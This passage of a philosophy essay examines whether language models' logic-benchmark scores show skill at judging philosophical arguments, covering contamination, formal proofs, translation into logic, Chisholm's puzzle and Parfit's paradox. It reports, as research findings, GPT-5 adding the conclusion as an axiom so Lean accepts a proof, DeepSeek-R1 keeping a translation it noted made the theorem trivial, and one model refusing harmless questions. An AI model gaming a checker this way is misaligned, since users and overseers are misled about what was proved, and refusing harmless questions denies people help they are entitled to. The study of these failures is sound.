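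On the scores given earlier, PrOntoQA is saturated in both senses, ProofWriter still separates models, and FOLIO is saturated in neither sense. Saturation is a problem for premise 2 because a saturated test gives only a lower bound on a model's deductive ability. A model that solves every five-step problem might fail at ten steps or might manage a hundred.

Saturation also has two possible causes, which cannot be told apart from the scores alone. Models may have improved, or their training data may have included the test questions or close copies of them (*contamination*), so that a model could recall an answer without working it out. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, collected the scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published on 52 benchmarks. At least one company's models had passed 80% on 27 of them, and all but two of the other 25 dated from 2024 or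 2025. Deveci and Ataman say it is generally unknown which cause matters more.

One way to test for recall is to alter a famous puzzle. For example, a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, but the boat can hold them all at once. A model that gives the traditional seven crossings has recalled the usual answer instead of solving the altered puzzle. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model had solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. Fewer than one answer in ten was wrong, so these errors made up less than 1% of all answers. The rate must be higher on the questions that invite such errors, but Kelly and colleagues do not report it. The 8% is also approximate, because an AI judge sorted the errors.

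Another way to test for contamination is to write new problems. If contamination explained the high scores on older tests, the same models should do much worse on problems that nobody had published when they were trained.

### Longer proofs and conclusions that do not follow

*QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this with a program that generates problems of a chosen size. The problems involve properties of single things, such as being perishable, but no relations between things, such as being taller than someone. Each starts as a chain of rules like "every A is B" and "every B is C". The number of rules in the chain is the problem's depth. The program then adds conditions with "and" and "or", so that "every B is C" might become "every B that is also D is C", or "every B is C or E". The number of added conditions is the width.

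A language model turns the result into English about food, animals, universities or mathematics. The model then translates the English back into logic, and a theorem prover confirms that the answer is unchanged. Depth and width both range from 5 to 20, whereas ProofWriter's proofs stop at depth 5. Some problems also include up to 20 irrelevant rules. The 2,880 problems are divided equally between "true", "false" and "unknown". The table gives the percentage of each type that the models got right.

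| Model | Reasoning mode | All | True | False | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 99.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 97.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | High | 97.4 | 99.4 | 93.9 | 99.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | On | 92.2 | 98.1 | 86.4 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | On | 90.9 | 99.1 | 90.3 | 83.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 80.0 | 98.0 | 67.5 | 74.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Off | 76.2 | 83.5 | 68.5 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 63.5 | 70.9 | 52.3 | 67.2 |
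| GPT-5.4 | Off | 60.3 | 77.1 | 11.9 | 92.0 |

The top two scores are good evidence that contamination is not the main explanation, at least for the best models. Both models also lost relatively little accuracy from the smallest problems to the largest. Qwen3.5-27B dropped 9 points and DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning on, dropped 13.

Adding 20 irrelevant rules separated the models further. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell by less than one point, Claude Sonnet 4.6's by about nine, and Qwen3-32B's by about 26. The extra length did not cause the drops, because Qwen3-32B lost only one point when the researchers added a similar amount of plain filler.

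Accuracy varied with the correct answer, a pattern that a five-model average or a test with only true conclusions would hide. Five of the six models with reasoning on got at least 98% of the "true" problems right, but two of those five fell below 85% on the "unknown" ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly answered "unknown" to 30% of the "false" problems. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues suggest that this happens because models reason forwards. If a conclusion is true, deriving consequences from the premises eventually produces it. To show that it is false, a model has to derive its denial, which the problem does not state as a target.

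GPT-5.4 made this mistake on a problem about whether some animal builds nests, has webbed feet and lacks stripes. The premises ruled out such an animal, but GPT-5.4 answered "unknown" on the grounds that they neither established nor excluded one. It got the problem right when five irrelevant rules were present, so it could do the reasoning but failed to do it the first time.

Refuting a claim and showing that nobody has established it are both a large part of philosophical argument. Judging from these results, a reader who saw only the scores on valid arguments would overestimate how well some models do either. The overestimate would be slight for GPT-5.4, and there would be none for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

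These results also make some older findings out of date, such as the failure of OpenAI's 2022 models on PrOntoQA's hardest five-step problems. They do not show whether the "curse of complexity" described in ZebraLogic still applies, because large grid puzzles require searching through far more combinations.

### Whether the subject matter changes the verdict

Validity depends on form, so a reasoner with a firm grasp of it should give the same verdict regardless of an argument's content. But people are more likely to call an argument valid when they believe its conclusion, a tendency psychologists call belief bias. Language models learn from human writing, so one might expect them to share this bias.

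QMFOL allows a partial test, because the same logical structures appear under each of its four topics. With reasoning on, DeepSeek-V3.2 got 96.7% of the problems about universities right but only 77.9% of those about mathematics. For about one in six mathematics problems, it got the problem wrong but solved those with the same structure on all three other topics. One problem had the premise that every natural number is a multiple of 2, and the model had to judge whether it followed that no natural number is a Mersenne number. The correct answer was "unknown". DeepSeek-V3.2 used the fact that Mersenne numbers have the form 2ⁿ − 1, which makes them odd, and answered "true".

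Using outside knowledge is sensible in everyday life, but it is a mistake here because the question was what follows from the premises alone. Philosophers often need to ask that about premises they think are false, for instance to show that a theory has absurd consequences. A reasoner that adds outside knowledge cannot tell them what follows from those premises.

The best models barely showed the effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy varied by about one point across the topics and GPT-5.4's by less than one and a half. This is encouraging, but it tests belief bias only indirectly, because Zheng, Zhao and colleagues did not compare believable conclusions with unbelievable ones. They also used only four topics, none of which people hold strong opinions about. A model whose accuracy doesn't change when the topic is food might still tend to accept invalid arguments for popular moral views.

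### Right answers from invalid steps

The evidence so far has been about answers, but a model can get an answer right without a valid argument for it, especially when there are only two or three to choose from. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for this in *Beyond Correctness* by translating models' written reasoning into first-order logic and checking each step with a theorem prover. They applied the method to 10,830 responses from ten models, on problems from ProofWriter, FOLIO and a more varied successor to PrOntoQA.

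GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o both answered one ProofWriter problem correctly, so grading only the answers would have given both models full credit. Only GPT-4o gave a valid argument. GPT-3.5 Turbo made unsupported claims at two steps and contradicted the premises at a third, and its correct steps together did not prove the answer.

The method distinguishes several ways this can happen. A response may include a false step that the proof doesn't use, which does little harm. Every step may be correct but the chain never reaches the conclusion. Or the response may contain bad steps and no proof, in which case the right answer was probably luck. Models trained for reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 in particular, produced more coherent chains than other models with similar accuracy. However, the automatic translation limits how much one can conclude, because on FOLIO the formal version of a problem had the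 same answer as the original only 71% of the time, even after repeated attempts.

The models in that study are also old now. The more recent *Prove What You Can* suggests that invalid steps have become uncommon. On its three tests with "uncertain" answers, a prover confirmed 93% of the steps that models proposed. It rejected 2.8% of steps that used modus ponens, compared with over 20% of those that combined several inferences or reworded an earlier claim. Some of the rejected steps were probably valid ones that the software translated badly.

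### Writing complete proofs in ProofGrid

Translation problems disappear if the model has to write a formal proof of something already stated in symbols. Arkoudas and Batzoglou's ProofGrid test takes this approach. Its 15 tasks include writing proofs, finding errors in them and filling in missing parts. Most use a proof language for "and", "or", "not" and "if" that is small enough to explain in full in a short prompt.

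Each step in this style of proof follows an explicit rule. To prove "if P then R" from "if P then Q" and "if Q then R", one assumes P, derives Q from the first premise and R from the second, and then closes the assumption to obtain "if P then R". A program checks each line and reports the first real error. It does not fail a model for trivial slips of notation, such as a misplaced symbol.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou gave the tasks to 24 models released from late 2024 onwards. On a basic proof-writing task, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%, DeepSeek 3.1 scored 49% and GPT-4.1 scored 35%. These models had scored within four points of each other on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems that requires only final answers. OpenAI's o4-mini had an advertised score of 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, an American competition for school students, but scored 6% on a harder proof-writing task, where o3 scored 22%. Models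 with similar scores on final answers can therefore differ greatly in how well they write proofs.

Part of the difference lies in carrying out a proof rather than planning it. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that strong models often had a good overall strategy but made errors in the details. More surprisingly, models often used an inference in a proof that they rejected when given it on its own. For example, a model might infer "P" from "if P then Q" and "Q" in a forty-line proof, but correctly answer that P doesn't follow when asked about that step separately.

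Arkoudas and Batzoglou call this epistemic instability, and measure it with an Epistemic Stability Index that compares the inferences in a model's proofs with its separate verdicts on them. Even the top models in their study were highly unstable. This bears on premise 2 because most benchmark questions ask for a verdict on an argument someone else supplied. A model can be excellent at that and still not apply the same standards to its own arguments. Its confidence may not reveal the problem, since many of the models were also overconfident about their answers when they filled gaps in proofs.

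A checker can also pass a proof that fails to establish its conclusion. If a model adds the conclusion to its premises, every line of the proof is valid, but the proof doesn't show that the conclusion follows from the original premises. GPT-5 did this in some of the runs where Kim and colleagues separated translation from proof, as the part on putting ordinary language into logical form explains.

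The ProofGrid scores above are from 2024 and 2025 models, so they are a poor guide to the best current ones. On some of ProofGrid's hardest tasks, every model in the study failed, but current models may not.

### Machine-checked proofs of major theorems

The strongest evidence that current systems can reason deductively comes from mathematics. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. This algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP had been open since the late 1970s. It implies that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of a square table of numbers, a quantity similar to the determinant, grows faster than any polynomial in the table's size. Both companies supplied versions of their proofs for the proof checker Lean. Kelly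 and colleagues mention other formally verified work, including progress on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow and a Lean formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

None of the doubts about benchmarks applies to such a proof. A model cannot have memorized the proof of an open problem, and Lean would reject a proof whose invalid steps happened to cancel out. The reasoning is also far longer and more varied than anything in PrOntoQA or FOLIO. So the strongest systems do have great deductive ability, even if benchmark scores don't establish it. Premise 2 treats a high score as evidence of that ability, but for these systems the proofs are better evidence.

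It is less clear what successful proofs show about a model's ordinary answers. People don't hear about the failed attempts. A system with a proof checker can also throw away a bad step and try again. If each attempt at a step has an even chance of success, ten independent attempts give a 99.9% chance that at least one works, and the checker identifies it. The finished proof is then completely reliable, even though the model was wrong half the time. Someone who asks a model about an argument in ethics usually gets a single attempt, without a checker.

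### Reliability over many steps

*Humanity's First Exam* tries to measure this difference between what a model can do and what it does every time. It has 136 families of four questions, which require the same skill but vary the names, order or layout. Kelly and colleagues asked each question six times. From the number of right answers, they calculated the chance that a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each question in a family four times.

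The consistency score is a demanding standard. Suppose a model gets three of a family's four questions right every time and the fourth right five times out of six. Its accuracy on a single try is 23 out of 24, or 96%. But only a third of the ways to choose four of the six attempts at the fourth question avoid the wrong one, so its consistency score for the family is 33%.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their consistency scores averaged 86% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Small differences in accuracy became large differences in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than seven points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29 points behind on consistency, partly because it refused to answer a few harmless questions.

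These figures do not measure deductive reliability. Visual errors, such as miscounting the objects in a picture, made up 73% of the wrong answers, and only two of the 136 families test logical deduction. Kelly and colleagues also began with questions that some model had already got wrong. Deduction was the category in which people did worst, but models almost always got it right.

The general point about consistency still matters for long arguments, because one bad step can be enough to make an argument invalid. If each step is right with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance that n steps are all right is pⁿ:

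| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

A reasoner that is right 98% of the time at each step will get through a twenty-step argument without error only about two times in three. To have a 95% chance, it would need 99.7% accuracy at each step.

The best models seem to do better than that on simple, explicit premises. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed close to 99% on QMFOL problems with chains of twenty rules. If a right answer required every step to be right, each step would be about 99.95% reliable. That figure counts any errors the model corrected, and occasional lucky guesses, as successes, so it describes the whole process of reasoning and checking.

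Errors also cluster on particular questions rather than occurring independently. If they were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would get 16 attempts in a row right only about 61% of the time, far below the 86% that Kelly and colleagues found. Similarly, a model might get most twenty-step arguments right but fail on a few that contain a step it reliably gets wrong.

Epistemic instability may be partly correctable, since a model that rejects a bad inference in isolation could review its own argument one step at a time. If the review caught nine errors in ten, a reliability of 0.98 per step would rise to 0.998, and the chance of twenty sound steps would rise from 67% to 96%. But the model would have to catch errors that it made the first time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model sometimes got right. The rest came from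 questions that it got wrong on all six attempts, and having the same model review those answers would probably not have helped.

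## Putting ordinary language into logical form

Premise 3 is that a reasoner who has mastered deduction can apply it to philosophical arguments in ordinary language. When AI systems have proved theorems in Lean, they have worked from statements that mathematicians had already made precise. Philosophers' sentences are rarely that precise, so someone has to decide what they mean before anyone can check what follows from them.

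### What a proof checker certifies

Suppose a club has the rule "Only members may vote", and Dana is a member. With M for "is a member" and V for "may vote", the rule is ∀x (Vx → Mx), which means that whoever may vote is a member. A careless translator might write ∀x (Mx → Vx), which means that every member may vote. This formula and Dana's membership imply that Dana may vote, and Lean would accept the proof. But the club might bar members who owe fees, so the conclusion does not follow from the English premises.

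A formalization is *faithful* if its formulas mean the same as the original English sentences. Thatikonda, Han and colleagues (*Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning*, 2026) point out that parsers and theorem provers can detect syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, but not a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning. Such a formula sometimes still leads to the right answer, in which case researchers usually miss the error.

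### Whether models bend the premises to get a proof

Kim and colleagues tested whether models exploit this gap by changing the premises until a proof succeeds. They gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 problems, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval, another test of multi-step inference. The models had to choose their own symbols, write the premises as axioms and the conclusion as a theorem, and prove the theorem or its negation in Lean 4. When Lean rejected an attempt, the model received the error messages and could try again.

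In the one-pass design, the model wrote the formalization and the proof together. In some runs it chose the answer, and in others the researchers told it which answer to prove, even if that answer did not follow. They repeated these runs with a hint that a literal translation might not be enough.

Lean accepted 87% to 99% of the one-pass outputs, depending on the model and the instructions. Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming, and the models usually reported failure when the requested answer did not follow. An AI judge examined 124 wrong answers that came with accepted proofs and rated the formalization faithful in 95 of them. A valid proof from faithful premises should give the right answer, so in each of those cases either the official answer was faulty or the judge missed something. The hint seemed to encourage bad translations, which the judge found in 17 of the 49 wrong answers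 given with the hint and in 12 of the other 75.

In the two-stage design, the model first wrote only the formalization. The researchers then told it to prove the theorem without changing the axioms, but GPT-5 still added axioms 107 times in 909 runs. Kim and colleagues analysed 105 of these additions and found that 59 were the conclusion itself. Another 17 were common knowledge that the premises left out, 13 had no basis, and 12 made the axioms contradictory. GPT-5 tended to add axioms after a proof attempt had failed. Its accuracy on FOLIO was 70%, compared with 85% in one pass. The design may partly explain the lower accuracy, because the model could not repair a poor formalization.

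DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed its axioms. Its mistakes came in the first stage, where it mistranslated premises. Comparing the two stages reveals added axioms but not premises that were already wrong in the first.

Both problems occur in case 177, from FOLIO. The last summer Olympics took place in Tokyo, and one premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo. The conclusion is that the United States won the most medals in the last summer Olympics, and the official answer is "true".

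GPT-5 translated the premise as a fact about a place, WonMostMedalsInLocation(US, Tokyo), and the conclusion as a fact about an event, WonMostMedalsInEvent(US, LastOlympics). Both translations are faithful to the English, but no axiom connects the two predicates. The proof needs a bridging premise: if a country won the most medals in the place where an event was held, it won the most medals at that event. GPT-5 instead added the conclusion as an axiom, then answered "uncertain", acknowledging that the axiom was illegitimate.

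DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as wonMostMedals(US, lastOlympic), the same formula it used for the conclusion. Its written reasoning included the remark that this reading "would make the theorem trivial", but the model used it anyway and answered "true". The judge did not notice. Grading only the answers would therefore reward the unfaithful translation and penalize the faithful one.

The bridging premise is also false as a general rule, because Tokyo hosted the 1964 Olympics too, where the Soviet Union won more medals than the United States. Human readers hardly notice this because they infer from context which Games the premise is about.

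Philosophical arguments also leave premises unstated, and these are often the ones most worth disputing. For example, "Animals feel pain, so it is wrong to eat them" becomes valid if we add "It is wrong to eat anything that can feel pain", but that premise also rules out eating a deer that died in an accident. "It is wrong to cause pain for the sake of a meal" avoids that result, but doesn't cover animals that farmers raise and kill painlessly. A proof checker would accept either premise as an axiom. Choosing between them requires judging what the author meant and which premise is more plausible.

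### Realistic prose and changes of wording

Most logic benchmarks avoid these difficulties. RuleTaker, PrOntoQA and ZebraLogic generate their sentences from a formal structure, so each sentence has an intended formula. People wrote FOLIO's sentences, and although they wrote them to be formalized, the sentences are still harder to translate. When the five models in *Prove What You Can* translated whole problems and a prover did the deduction, they averaged 100% on PrOntoQA and 97.2% on ProofWriter but only 77.5% on FOLIO. Some of the failures were translations that the prover could not run.

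*LLMEval-Logic* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) grades the formalizations as well as the answers. Its problems, written in Chinese, describe realistic situations. Examples on the team's website, LLMEval, include roommates' schedules and library loans. A formalization must pass a check by the Z3 solver and satisfy an expert-written checklist covering the stated constraints, the logical relations and the question being asked. The best of the 14 models scored 60.16% on the two checks combined, even though the researchers supplied the symbols. The best score for answers on the basic problems was 74.0%, so a right answer is probably not a reliable sign of a good formalization.

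Small changes in wording can also spoil a translation. In *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded problems from six tests without changing their logic, making at most two changes to each. GPT-4 translated the problems into formal logic, and solvers worked out the answers. Replacing names with pronouns or indirect descriptions lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points on average, and synonyms lowered it by about 22. GPT-4 often used one symbol for "student" and another for "the pupil", and a solver treats different symbols as unrelated. Accuracy improved when models first listed the expressions that meant the same thing. GPT-4 is an old model, so current ones may do much better.

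Philosophers face the opposite problem as well, because one word may need two symbols. Consider this argument:

- People who are not free are not morally responsible for what they do.
- Prisoners are not free.
- So prisoners are not morally responsible for what they do.

The argument is valid if a single symbol stands for "free" throughout. But the first premise is plausible only if "free" means able to choose what one does, and the second only if it means at liberty to leave. If each meaning has its own symbol, the argument is invalid. The change in meaning is easy to see here, but in a long argument about free will, critics may disagree about whether the author has used "free" in two senses.

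### Sentences with several defensible formalizations

So far, the difficulty has been to find the right formula, but sometimes there is more than one. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, a survey of the field, use the sentence "Every student passed some exam". Two of their translations are:

- ∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Exam(y) ∧ Passed(x, y)))
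- ∀x (Student(x) → PassedSomeExam(x))

Both formulas are correct, but different things follow from them. If we learn that the only exam was in logic, the first formula implies that every student passed logic. The second does not, because it treats passing some exam as a single property and does not represent exams separately. A third translation in the survey adds grades. Which of the three is best depends on what else one needs to say.

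Other sentences are ambiguous even after the symbols have been fixed. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026), the same group reviewed 275 FOLIO entries by hand. They judged 17.8% of the English sentences ambiguous, meaning at least two formulas that differ in meaning were defensible. They also judged 42.5% of the official formulas wrong, although people trained in logic had written them. They corrected 17 answer labels too, 8.4% of the total by their count, which suggests that FOLIO's ceiling is nearer 92% than the 96% estimated earlier. The two reviewers, both trained in mathematics and logic, at first disagreed about whether a formula was correct in 9.1% of cases. They settled these disagreements by discussion, which is harder to do for disagreements about ethics.

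### Chisholm's puzzle about duty

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle in 1963 in which the choice of formulas is itself a philosophical problem. It uses four sentences, which go roughly like this:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
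4. Jones does not go.

These could all easily be true, and none seems to follow from the others, so a good formalization should make them consistent and independent.

Standard deontic logic, the textbook logic of obligation, adds a symbol O for "it ought to be that". OA is true if A holds in every ideal situation, where an ideal situation is one in which everything is as it ought to be. Three rules follow:

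- If O(A → B) and OA, then OB.
- OA and O¬A are never both true, because there is at least one ideal situation.
- If A logically implies B, then OA implies OB.

With g for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming", the closest translation of the four sentences is:

1. Og
2. O(g → t)
3. ¬g → O¬t
4. ¬g

Lines 1 and 2 give Ot by the first rule, so Jones ought to tell them. Lines 3 and 4 give O¬t, so he ought not to tell them. The second rule forbids this combination, so four sentences that seemed consistent have become contradictory.

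One possible fix is to write the second sentence as g → Ot, to match the third, since both English sentences are conditionals about duty. But g → Ot follows from line 4 alone, because in this logic an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false. By the same reasoning, it would also follow that if Jones goes, he ought to burn the house down.

One could instead write the third sentence as O(¬g → ¬t), to match the second. Jones goes in every ideal situation, so any claim about what happens if he does not go is automatically true there. The new formula follows from line 1 by the third rule, but so does O(¬g → t), which is the opposite advice. The table shows all four combinations.

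| Second sentence | Third sentence | Defect | What follows about telling the neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| O(g → t) | ¬g → O¬t | The four lines contradict each other | Jones ought to, and ought not to |
| g → Ot | ¬g → O¬t | The second follows from the fourth | He ought not to |
| O(g → t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | The third follows from the first | He ought to |
| g → Ot | O(¬g → ¬t) | Both are redundant | Nothing |

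A proof checker would accept the derivation in every row. But this logic describes only ideal situations, and the third sentence is about what to do when someone has fallen short of the ideal.

Many philosophers conclude that the puzzle needs a different symbol, O(t | g), for "given that Jones goes, he ought to tell them". The four sentences are then consistent and independent, but it is no longer clear when a conditional duty becomes an actual one. Because Jones is not going, it seems that he ought not to tell them, but because he ought to go, it also seems that he ought to tell them. If a logic allows both inferences, the contradiction returns.

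This choice resembles a dispute in ethics about whether what people ought to do now depends on what they will later fail to do. Actualists think it does, and possibilists think it does not. If Jones could go but won't, an actualist can say he should not raise false hopes by announcing a visit, while a possibilist can say he should announce it and then go. So an important part of the philosophical work is choosing a formula before the deduction begins, and skill at deduction alone won't settle that choice.

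### Better translation and alternative readings

A defender of premise 3 can reply that translation is a skill like any other and that models are getting better at it. In *LogicSkills*, Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026) found that OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, translated 95.3% of sentences correctly, while the average for all ten models was about 70%. The test was fairly easy, because a program wrote the sentences and the prompt supplied the symbols with their meanings.

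Errors in the reference formulas have also made models look worse than they are. When Brunello and colleagues corrected FOLIO's formulas and symbol definitions, the measured accuracy of Google's Gemma 4 31B rose from 50.9% to 74.2%. On the unambiguous sentences, it was 82.7%.

The newest models may misread rules less often than they misapply them. In *HyperLogic* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a later revision of the *LLMEval-Logic* paper, misreadings made up only 12% to 26% of each model's errors on the main set of problems. For nearly every model, more than half of the errors came from missing some possibilities or including impossible ones. In the same study, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 200 ZebraLogic puzzles it was given, so scores on that benchmark are near the ceiling, but it got 77.6% of the study's new problems completely right.

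Models can also help people check translations. Brunello and colleagues had a model mark each FOLIO formula as right, wrong or uncertain. The "uncertain" label also covered sentences with several defensible readings. By reviewing the suspicious formulas first, people could bring the dataset to 90% accuracy after checking about a fifth of it, compared with more than three quarters without that guidance.

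Premise 3 is therefore fairly plausible for arguments whose meaning is not in dispute. When the meaning is disputed, a model could set out several readings and work out what follows from each, as the table does for Chisholm's sentences. This would help a philosopher who had noticed only one reading. Anyone choosing between the second and third rows would still have to decide whether Jones's failure to go changes what he ought to say. If they asked the model to choose, they would be relying on its philosophical judgment.

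## Why a valid argument can leave a philosophical question open

Premise 4a is that judging open philosophical questions well consists largely of deduction. We can test it apart from the problems of translation by supposing that everyone agrees on what an argument's sentences mean and that a proof checker has accepted the argument. As with the argument about oranges, the proof then shows that the premises and the denial of the conclusion cannot all be true, but it does not show which is false.

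### Implication and inference

Suppose you believe that the museum opens every Monday and that today is Monday. These beliefs imply that the museum is open today, but you arrive and find the doors locked. You would conclude that you were wrong about the timetable or the day, and you could not tell which from the implication alone.

Harman distinguishes implication from inference in *Logic and Reasoning* (1984) and develops the distinction further in the book *Change in View* (1986). Implication is the relation between the premises of a valid argument and its conclusion. Inference is a change in what someone believes, and it can mean dropping old beliefs as well as adding new ones. Modus ponens, the rule that P and "if P then Q" imply Q, is about implication, so it does not say that anyone who believes both premises should come to believe Q. If Q is absurd, it may be better to stop believing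 one of the premises.

Harman thinks even the rule "avoid inconsistency" has exceptions. People who find that their beliefs conflict may see no good way to fix them, and may do best to leave the conflict alone for now. He thinks most people should treat many paradoxes this way. A sensible person also believes that at least one of their beliefs is false, and once that belief is added to the others, they cannot all be true.

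Harman suggests that people revise their beliefs well when they change no more than they need to and end up with a view that explains more. Neither is a rule of deduction. Harman is unsure whether logic has any special role in reasoning, but admits feeling that it must.

### Parfit's mere addition paradox

The museum case is easy because you can check a calendar. In philosophy, people often agree that a set of claims is inconsistent and then disagree for decades about which one to reject. A well-known example comes from population ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The British philosopher Derek Parfit presented it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Here is a version with numbers, where a life with welfare above zero is worth living:

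| Population | People | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 at 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| A+ | 100 at 10 and 100 at 4 | 1,400 | 7 |
| B | 200 at 8 | 1,600 | 8 |

The extra people in A+ do not make anyone else worse off. A philosophy handout, *How many people should there be?*, compares A+ to Europe and America before Europeans knew that America existed, and A to a world where nobody ever settled America.

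Each of these four claims is plausible:

- *Addition*: A+ is not worse than A. It contains the same 100 people at 10, plus others whose lives are worth living.
- *Levelling*: B is better than A+. It has the same number of people, a higher average and no inequality.
- *Transitivity*: for any three populations, if one is better than another, and that one is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.
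- *Quality*: A is better than B, because everyone in A has a better life than anyone in B.

They cannot all be true. By Quality, A is better than B, and by Levelling, B is better than A+. By Transitivity, A is then better than A+, which contradicts Addition.

Since each claim can be true or false, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Logic excludes only the one in which all four are true. (Transitivity is about all populations, so it could hold for these three and still be false because of others.) The other fifteen are consistent, and in four of them just one claim is false.

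If we give up Quality because B contains more welfare, the same reasoning applies again with B in the place of A. Suppose that each round doubles the number of people and lowers everyone's welfare by a fifth, as the move from A to B does. After twenty rounds there are about 105 million people, each with a welfare of about 0.12. If each round is an improvement, this population is better than A, although its members' lives are barely worth living. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

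Philosophers have rejected each of the four claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* describes many of their proposals and the drawbacks of each.

Average utilitarians reject Addition, because the average falls from 10 in A to 7 in A+. But their theory also implies that if the only person in existence were in constant torment, adding a million people in very slightly milder torment would be an improvement, because it would raise the average. Most people find this much worse than the loss of Addition.

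Charles Blackorby and colleagues reject Addition in another way. In their theory, adding a life improves the world only if its welfare is above some critical level. A population's value is the total amount by which its members exceed that level, minus the total amount by which others fall short of it. If the level is 7, A is worth 300, A+ is worth 0 and B is worth 200. This ranks A above B and B above A+, as Quality and Levelling require. But adding 100 people at 4 lowers the value by 300, while adding ten people in torment at −20 lowers it by 270. The theory therefore implies that it is better to add the ten tormented people than the 100 people whose lives are worth living.

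Parfit suggested in 1986 that a loss in the quality of life might matter more than we would judge from the numbers alone. Perhaps the first step down from A means losing Mozart's music, and no number of slightly worse lives can make up for losing the best things in life. Someone who applies this to the move from A+ to B can reject Levelling.

Larry Temkin (1987) and Stuart Rachels (2001) question Transitivity. Temkin suggests that what matters in comparing two populations may depend on which two they are. The inequality in A+ seems harmless when we compare A+ with A, because it arises only from the existence of extra people. But it seems to count against A+ when we compare A+ with B, where the same number of people share a higher total equally. Without Transitivity, however, there may be no best option. If A+ were better than A, each of the three populations would be worse than one of the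 others.

Torbjörn Tännsjö (2002) rejects Quality and accepts the Repugnant Conclusion. Some people who accept it say that it seems repugnant only because nobody can properly imagine very large numbers. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) replies that even if we cannot imagine the numbers, we can understand the belief that no number of lives barely worth living would be enough.

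Parfit's own late answer relies on the fact that Addition, Levelling and Transitivity together imply only that A is not better than B. Concluding that B is better than A requires a further assumption, such as that any two populations can be ranked precisely, which Parfit denies. Your life as a fairly successful writer might be no worse than your life as a doctor, which might be no worse than your life as a slightly more successful writer. Yet the first life is worse than the third. "Not worse than" is therefore not transitive, although "better than" is. On this view, one can accept that each population in the series is no worse than the one before and still hold that the last is worse than A.

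Everyone in this dispute can accept that the proof is valid. They disagree about which claim to give up, and they could all get full marks on a test of deductive logic. This is a problem for premise 4a, because both sides have the ability such a test measures.

### How doubts about premises add up

A defender of 4a might reply that people rarely treat premises as simply true or false, but have more confidence in some than in others, and that they can perhaps use logic to work out how much confidence to have in the conclusion. They can, but only to a limited extent. The relevant result is named after the philosopher Ernest Adams, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits Patrick Suppes with proving it first.

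Call the probability that a statement is false its uncertainty, U. For a valid argument with premises P₁, …, Pₙ and conclusion C, Adams's bound is:

U(C) ≤ U(P₁) + … + U(Pₙ)

The proof is that if the argument is valid and C is false, at least one premise must be false. So the probability that C is false is at most the probability that some premise is false, which is at most the sum of the premises' separate uncertainties.

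Suppose a valid argument has four premises and you are 90% confident in each. The uncertainties add up to 40%, so the argument guarantees only that its conclusion is at least 60% likely. With ten such premises, it guarantees nothing. The earlier calculation of reliability per step concerned mistakes in reasoning, but this loss of confidence occurs even if every step is correct.

These figures are minimums, and C may be much more probable for other reasons. If the four premises are independent, for example, they are all true with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so C is at least that likely. But when the premises are consistent and the argument needs all of them, some assignment of probabilities always makes C exactly as uncertain as the bound allows.

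The same reasoning applies to the four claims about populations. At least one of them must be false, so their uncertainties must add up to at least 1. Nobody can consistently be 90% confident in all four. But here are two people who are both within the limit:

| Claim | Confidence of someone who leans towards total welfare | Confidence of someone who leans towards average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.9 | 0.3 |
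| Levelling | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Transitivity | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Quality | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Sum of uncertainties | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Logic and probability theory rule out many patterns of confidence, but they allow both of these. Choosing between them requires deciding whether Addition or Quality is more plausible.

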